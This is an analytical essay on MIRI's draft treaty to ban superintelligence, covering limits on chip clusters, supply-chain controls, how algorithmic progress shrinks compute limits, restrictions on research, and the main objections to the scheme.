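If the treaty let people keep 1,000 unmonitored chips, they could complete a prohibited run in under two weeks. A limit below 16 would make cheating harder, but inspectors would have to find even smaller groups of machines, and the drafters already expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to locate. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, which looks unrealistic because the appendix allows two years for the smallest ones.

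Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares this limit to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect many universities and mid-sized companies but few individuals.

The proposed duties resemble nuclear material accounting. Governments would submit a register listing the location, type and serial numbers of their clustered chips and update it every 90 days. Before moving any AI chip, they would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to larger sites and use them remotely.

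An owner might try to evade the rule by splitting a large cluster into small ones. The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second connect them, or if they work on the same task. That wording closes the legal gap, much as "by whatever method" does in the chemical treaty, but inspectors would still have to discover that the small clusters were connected. Sixty-three separate sets of 16 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days if their owners could make them work together efficiently.

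### Further up the supply chain

Registering today's chips would achieve little if factories kept producing unregistered ones. Article VI therefore extends the monitoring to production. The table lists each step beside the closest weapons control.

| Item | Rule in the draft | Closest weapons control |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Members may trade them, with tracking; sales to non-members presumptively refused | The chemical treaty's ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members |
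| Memory, logic chips, packaging and testing | Monitoring from fabrication onward; production halts where monitoring is not possible | Reports on centrifuge manufacture under the Additional Protocol |
| Machines for making AI chips | Every sale needs the agreement of both the United States and China | Suppliers' conditions on selling enrichment plants |
| Other advanced chips | Sales to non-members need authorisation and tracking | End-use certificates for Schedule 3 chemicals |
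| Total output of AI chips | The United States and China may cap it | The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals; the limits on Iran's centrifuges |

The drafters themselves cite as precedents the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) clause on "especially designed or prepared" equipment, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the US chip controls. They also cite CoCom, the Cold War arrangement through which Western governments kept semiconductors and other goods from the Communist bloc. For factory inspections, they point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch a plant's gates for thirteen years and weigh, or in some cases X-ray, large vehicles as they left.

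The rules are stricter for chipmaking machines than for chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep supplying them for many. MIRI's drafters worry about a country that joins, builds a chip industry with the coalition's help and then leaves. The NPT has the same weakness and requires only three months' notice of withdrawal. The MIRI draft requires a year, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The drafters say they found no clear precedent for this condition, and a government determined to leave would probably ignore it.

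The rule on machines applies to sales "within or between" member states. Read literally, it would require China's consent before an American toolmaker could supply a factory in Arizona, and no supplier group has that power over its members.

The rule on other advanced chips has the widest commercial reach. It covers any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which manufacturers have used for more than a decade in phones, cars and household electronics. The drafters expect little effect on ordinary trade because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large, fast memory and specialised circuits. This reasoning holds for monitoring factories, but Article VI has no exemption for chips already inside a phone or a car, so a non-member's imports of ordinary electronics could need authorisation too.

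*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls even further up the supply chain. It calls for an international register of the things chip factories need, including lithography machines, chip-design software, lenses and lasers, the patterned masks used in printing circuits, and ultra-pure gases such as tungsten hexafluoride. It also proposes production quotas for AI chips, modelled partly on the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for makers of controlled medicines. Al Ramiah and colleagues see the control of precursors under the Chemical Weapons Convention as a strong analogy, and the gases on their register are themselves chemicals. The register would need the same constant revision as the Australia Group's list, and many more companies would have to comply with it than with the MIRI draft.

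### Whether chips resemble fissile material

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to fissile material because, they argue, computing power largely determines what a model can do, much as the quantity of material affects a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to build a model and its scores on standard tests. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, Ansari (2026) finds that chips and nuclear material are both dual-use and expensive to produce, that inspectors can count or weigh both, and that a few suppliers dominate production of each.

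A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. It performs operations for years, and these add up as a centrifuge's separative work does. The finished model's weights correspond to the enriched uranium, except that a thief can copy them. The drafters' table of cluster sizes and times is the same kind of calculation that American officials made when they limited Iran to about 5,000 working centrifuges. Hidden or improved machines could invalidate either calculation.

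A member could quickly break a ban that leaves the chips in place. If it expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The drafters considered having governments decommission the existing chips and the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided the chips' civilian value justified keeping them, and rely on monitoring and a firm response to deter cheating.

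Chip controls start with an advantage over nuclear controls because the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. Several countries have built centrifuges with little foreign help, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and three companies dominate the market for the fast memory used with them. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the drafters suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

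This advantage may not last. China is building its own supply chain, and the restrictions of the past four years have given it more reason to do so. Ansari estimates that restricted countries' own factories and better methods for training on scattered chips could erode the leverage by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic assumption. Some of the monitoring technology a treaty would need, such as counters built into the chips, could take six to eight years or more to develop and install.

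Chips are much harder to detect than uranium. They are not radioactive, so a radiation sensor at a border would not detect a suitcase of them. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 7 megawatts for the chips alone, and its cooling equipment and power supply are usually visible in satellite images. But sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

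The chips already in circulation make this worse. The drafters estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If only 1% of the lower figure stayed hidden and ended up in one building, the owner could reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days. The drafters therefore reject monitoring only new chips. They argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if those become a small share of the world's total. The IAEA has a similar problem with Iran's uncounted centrifuges.

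The draft treaty would permit most civilian use of AI, because most people and companies that rely on AI run finished models and do not train large ones. Data centres would operate under monitoring, much as power reactors do under IAEA safeguards. Governments would still have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that hold commercial and military secrets, a situation in which Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail. The drafters would give inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites but concede that unequal treatment could look unfair.

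Fast improvement in chips could eventually make the 16-chip limit as impractical as the computer limits of the 1990s. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If consumer machines doubled in speed every two years, a machine with a third of an H100's capacity today would pass the limit in about 11 years. The proposal would also restrict research on better AI chips to try to slow this improvement.

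### Objections to the draft

The drafters acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI, ending the American lead, and hurting industry and financial markets. They reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no other field would tolerate such a risk. Governments could reduce the losses by buying chips from their owners or subsidising electricity at the monitored sites. The argument depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. A government that put the risk at one in ten thousand would have no reason to accept these losses, and the drafters offer it little beyond the hope that leaders will come to see the danger.

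Monitoring would be a heavier burden for small countries because they have smaller economies and weaker intelligence services. In a separate reply to critics, MIRI researchers suggest that the United States and China pay for most of the early work, and that poorer members get technical help and access to the coalition's computers. This resembles the NPT's bargain, but many governments think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of it, so those governments may want firmer promises this time.

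Sovereignty is a more serious objection. Ansari warns that countries that import chips will resist any system that lets a few chip-producing states switch off importers' hardware. The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation as a possible tool and leaves the decision to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. These two could also amend the treaty by mutual agreement, while other members could only make recommendations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, any party can block an amendment. Countries outside the MIRI treaty would have no vote, yet they could face sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes if they tried to build superintelligence.

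The drafters answer that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no country can have a right to build it. They also say that the council could admit more members and that a small council can react quickly. For example, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the 16-chip limit for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, whereas changing the chemical schedules takes most of a year. Speed is a good reason for a small technical body, but it does not justify letting two governments rewrite the treaty for everyone else.

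Critics also fear that control over chips would concentrate power within countries. A government with a register of every large cluster would know who could build competing AI, and Ansari notes that established companies might use the rules to keep out rivals and academic researchers. The drafters accept that officials could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. The drafters propose multilateral control, narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards. Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but less reassuring to people who doubt that it is and would have to live with the register anyway.

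### Regulating developers instead of inputs

Many of these objections are weaker if governments regulate how companies build AI and leave the chips alone. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes such laws in California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. In September 2026 a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on AI laboratories to negotiate a common limit on their pace, with outside verification. The limit would be voluntary, and the letter describes it as an addition to government action.

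Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed the most prominent version. In June he compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before allowing them to fly. He added detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause and believes the size of the danger depends heavily on how developers work. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), the ideas met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

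The waiting period addresses a risk that the MIRI draft largely leaves out. Its drafters assumed in August 2025 that running existing models would do little to advance superintelligence, so they concentrated on training. That assumption is now out of date. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the waiting period to itself, which would make little sense if its models contributed nothing to their successors. The drafters had warned that once models could automate AI research, a treaty would also need more invasive measures to control how people use them.

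Conduct rules are much easier to enforce. Officials need to watch only the few companies that build the strongest models, and they don't have to search universities for clusters of more than 16 chips. An American law of this kind also would not need China's agreement. But it gives up control over developers the law can't reach, such as a foreign laboratory or a thief who has copied a model's weights. It also relies on testing to detect danger in time, which the MIRI drafters think nobody can yet do reliably. And it lets developers keep making models more capable as long as the models pass the tests.

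The MIRI treaty would give up the medical and scientific benefits that Amodei hopes stronger models will bring, and it requires cooperation between two rivals. In return, it would leave a margin for error if the tests were wrong. The choice between the designs depends mostly on whether developers can learn to make much stronger models safe while building them. If they can, a ban would sacrifice a great deal for little gain, but otherwise even well-run laboratories would somewhat later produce what the treaty is meant to prevent.

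In practice, the two approaches overlap. Amodei also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, partly because American rules on conduct would not bind Chinese developers. An American company could also avoid such rules by training its next model in a country without them. Regulators would then need to know which foreign data centres had enough chips to train it.

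## Algorithms and research publication in a proposed AI ban

Limits on chips work only while developers need a lot of chips. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a limit that is safe one year may be too high the next. The MIRI draft therefore restricts AI research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a ban would fail without it.

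### A limit that has to shrink

Suppose the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls by a factor g each year. To keep that level out of reach, a limit on computing has to fall at the same rate:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Here C(0) is the limit at the start and C(t) is the limit after t years. The drafters use g = 3, a figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho and colleagues, who studied models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates.

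If g = 3, the draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to 5.3 chips after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. MIRI puts most consumer PCs at between a tenth and a third of an H100, so the limit would reach ordinary computers in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor computers like these and think it would be wrong to try.

The cap on training has the same problem. After a little over four years at g = 3, a developer could use an unmonitored run of 10^22 operations to train a model that once would have required 10^24, the most the draft allows.

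Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters credit the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with cutting the computing needed about sevenfold when it appeared in 2017. After a similar discovery, a 16-chip limit would have to be lowered to two chips, with little warning, to remain as strict. The drafters also worry that an approach other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) might need little computing from the start.

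Several other estimates of g are close to the drafters' figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Estimates tend to be higher when they include post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets 6 with its main method. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, gave a best guess of 10 and an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, expects about 20, with an 80%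 range of 2 to 200.

| Factor g | Limit after 1 year (H100s) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the limit is one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 30 months |
| 6 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 19 months |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 14 months |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 11 months |

The higher figures are based on little data. Scher took a dozen benchmark scores and measured how fast the least training computing used to reach each one fell over time. The results for individual scores ranged from a factor of 2 a year to almost 30,000. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that such a wide range shows the method is unreliable, but agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba support them both on that point. The later model came out about seven and a half months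 after the earlier one and did better with about a tenth of the training computing.

Scher measured catch-up, or how fast developers match an ability that someone else has already reached. They can do this partly by distilling a stronger model, though Ho points out that distillation does not give them abilities beyond that model's. A ban on superintelligence aims to stop AI stronger than any that exists, so a lower value of g is probably the better guide to how long its limits would last. The higher values matter more for estimating how many people could soon copy today's best models.

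### Whether better methods need bigger computers

The formula assumes that g stays the same however little computing people have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers removed recent improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements had cut the computing needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, the design that the transformer replaced, but the actual advantage at that scale was 7.9-fold.

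The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated that it was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more as computing grows: the transformer and a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data.

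If future progress is similar, a cap on computing would slow the progress that threatens to undermine it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this argument to the MIRI draft and concludes that a hard cap on training makes a research ban less necessary. Using figures from an earlier version of the experiments, the essay estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as computing grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if computing had stayed at 10^18 operations. The limit of sixteen chips would fall to one after four halvings, which would take 52 months at the slower rate instead of 28.

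By contrast, the essay argues that slowing research would be hard under plans that let training runs keep growing. Even a clumsy version of a good method stands out on bigger computers, so it would be difficult to stop researchers from finding it.

These experiments provide limited evidence. The largest used about 10^18 operations, and Ho notes that the results depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The researchers did not test post-training or run their own experiments on training data. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the progress, partly because models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in the computing used to train them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also found improvements that work at any scale, with a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The draft's cap is about a million times higher than the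 computing used in the largest experiment, so developers who obeyed it could still use much of what the transformer offers.

To study how much computing researchers need to discover new methods, Peter Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, catalogued 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that a cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could repeat in about 11 hours at the speed the drafters assume. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes the same point about two other major advances. The commenter argues that what matters is whether small experiments can reveal methods that work at large scale.

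Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so the count omits failed attempts and many later tests on bigger models. The median computing used to develop an innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that growth continues, the median will reach the draft's cap of 10^24 operations in 2028.

The evidence weakens the claim that the limit must fall threefold every year, but someone with a few chips could still discover a method as important as the transformer. Under the limit, they might not realise how valuable it was, which would protect the ban until a country left the treaty and tried the method on a large cluster. The drafters' worry about sudden jumps is therefore a better argument for restricting research than the steady trend they put first.

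### When AI does the research

The drafters were writing in 2025, when people still did most AI research. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

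OpenAI reported the same month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that in October its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules when the company described its progress in September.

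METR measured ability at tasks, not savings in computing, so its result does not give a new value of g. But if better methods arrived twice as fast, a g of 3 would become 9, and the 16-chip limit would fall to 1.8 chips in one year instead of two.

Automating research also changes what inspectors have to monitor. A company could run thousands of copies of a capable model on chips that the treaty allows it to keep, and use them to develop better training methods. That would still break the rules, but inspectors might learn nothing about it from interviewing employees. They would have to examine what the models were doing, which is the more invasive kind of control that the drafters warned about.

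*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. Unless the ban also stopped that kind of progress, the same chips could run about three times as many AI researchers each year as the year before.

The supply of chips may still limit automated research, because the AIs doing it need chips both to think and to run experiments. Ho expects this bottleneck to be strong, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that millions of virtual researchers would have trouble dividing up their work and combining the results. Both points make monitoring data centres more valuable to a ban and tracking human scientists less valuable.

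### What the MIRI draft restricts

Article VIII covers research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI toward superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing it needs
- ways to train a model across scattered computers outside monitored sites, or to get around the training limits
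- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would classify this work as either "banned" or "controlled". Scientists could do controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. The draft does not assign any of the four kinds to either class, so it leaves one of the most important decisions to the division.

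The ban on the second class of research also prohibits members from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or providing controlled tools or chips for it. The drafters made the list long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and they wanted each government to be responsible for its part.

Research on specific applications is exempt if it does not advance general abilities. The examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. A hospital could therefore develop a model that finds tumours in scans. If its engineers found a way to train any large model with a tenth of the computing power, they would have to report it through a secure channel and could not publish it if the division banned it.

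The division could also redefine what counts as restricted when conditions change. Without this power, researchers could move to an approach the treaty had not named, much as weapons makers turned to unlisted chemicals. But because the definition could change, scientists planning a five-year project could not tell from the treaty whether their work would remain legal.

### How inspectors would check

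Under Article IX, each member would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers near the boundary of restricted research and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked close to them, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interviews. Officials could also monitor these people's employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

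The drafters consider this feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A wider group of about 70,000 people attends the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. The drafters admit that a few researchers developing another kind of AI on ordinary computers might escape notice.

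Inspectors reviewing a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would also confirm that it used only approved methods. An unfamiliar technique in the code would suggest that someone had done restricted research. This is probably the most practical part of the scheme, because a discovery is easier to detect when somebody uses it on many chips. It is also an advantage over Section T of the Iran deal, which banned certain computer simulations without any agreed way to check. These reviews would not catch someone who used a new method in a run below 10^22 operations.

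### The treaty draft that accompanies the book

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's website has its own treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Much of its wording matches the MIRI draft, but its research rules are broader.

| | MIRI draft | Book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Restricted if the effect on general-purpose AI would be large | Restricted if they improve frontier models' abilities or efficiency at all |
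| AI other than machine learning | Restricted if it would materially advance toward superintelligence | All research restricted |
| Research on specific applications | Exempt | No exemption |
| Interviews | By the United States and China | By the treaty's own agency |
| Tracking of researchers | Employment | Employment and whereabouts |
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |

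The book's draft defines frontier methods to include the selection of training data and the software that splits text into pieces for a model to read. A graduate student who made either slightly more efficient would be doing restricted research, though the agency might classify it as controlled and let it continue. The definition leaves out techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as better prompts. This is a considerable gap because developers now get much of their models' usefulness from organising them into agents. The MIRI draft partly closes the gap by including advances in how people run models.

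The book's draft would let the agency's head change which research is restricted, using the same 30-day emergency power that covers the chip limit. A scientist could therefore have to stop an experiment the day after lawfully starting it.

The MIRI draft's narrower wording would do less damage to ordinary computer science, and its exemption for applications would be easier to defend to hospitals and manufacturers. The book's draft gives other countries a larger say. Governments that had to impose such rules on their own scientists would probably want these features of both drafts.

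### Objections to restricting research

The boundaries are vague. Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate text, so it would have looked like a specific application. Its importance for general-purpose AI became clear only in later years. The drafters say the division would advise researchers on doubtful cases. The US Energy Department plays a similar role for Restricted Data, but its officials must leave doubtful cases unclassified, and Article VIII has no such protection.

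Free speech is a greater obstacle in the United States, where a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The proposal cites Restricted Data as a precedent, but the constitutionality of Restricted Data is unsettled. AI papers would be harder to suppress than bomb designs because scientists have published AI research openly for decades and the harm from any one paper on efficient training is remote. An explanation of a method is also closer to ordinary speech than a file of model weights is.

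The proposal suggests that governments begin with controls on research funding and publication. Conditions on grants carry less legal risk than a ban on publishing, but they would miss most frontier research because companies pay for it themselves.

A ban could also hinder the safety research it is meant to make time for. One technique trains a model to prefer answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it largely to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made models much more useful, and Barnett lists it among the sources of algorithmic progress. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, so it might restrict a similar discovery today.

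The draft nevertheless suggests lifting the ban only after researchers have built a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend. They would have to do this on existing models or on new ones below the cap, because the drafters think stronger models are too dangerous to experiment on. That may be right, but methods that work on weaker models might fail on stronger ones, so the condition could be very hard to meet. The division could help by treating safety work as controlled research and reviewing it quickly.

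Another objection is that the knowledge is already public. Nobody can withdraw the detailed descriptions published with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Secret methods spread too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that after OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories built similar models within months, some with several times less training compute. The drafters can reply that they want to stop new improvements, and that the cap on training limits what anyone can do with existing ones. That is a fair answer, but the wording leaves unclear whether a lecturer could teach a breakthrough published just before the treaty took effect.

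The o1 case suggests that hiding the details of a discovery delays others by only months once they know it works. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the computing power, which is a reason to put more effort into controlling chips than papers.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on publishing weights. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and do not think people will lose control of it in a sudden leap.

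Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such policies are very hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and a malicious developer can ignore a licence requirement. As the computing needed for a given ability falls, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to keep the restrictions working. Narayanan and Kapoor see this shrinking limit as a reason to give up on the limit, whereas the MIRI drafters would restrict research too.

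Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product built on it. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce will also be badly prepared if a model's weights leak. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences where attacks would occur. For example, governments could fund better software security or tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

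Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may take few resources to carry out and be nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get the new tools first. They also want to stop everyone, including the leading companies, from building superintelligence, so the complaint about concentrated power applies less to their proposal than to a licensing system, though it still applies to the governments that would run the treaty.

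The disagreement depends mainly on whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect. If it is not, resilience is clearly better, because it helps against ordinary misuse and does not require officials to supervise scientists. But patching software would not be enough against a superintelligence. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes it harder to assume that AI research itself will progress slowly. It does not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's point about enforcement, since faster research would make the limit shrink faster.

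### What laboratories already withhold

AI companies already keep much of their research secret without a treaty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November assessment, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. The company has a commercial interest in not helping its rivals, but the draft bans publication for the same reason that Anthropic gave.

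The secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous the research is. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of which the public could see in full. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small.

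In the November assessment, METR could examine the internal evidence before Anthropic redacted it. An inspector under Article IX would similarly see confidential research, but would report to the Executive Council instead of the public. However, METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and a treaty inspector would need a right of access.

Voluntary secrecy also slows only a company's competitors. Anthropic can still use everything it removed from METR's report to build its next model, a use the MIRI draft would forbid.
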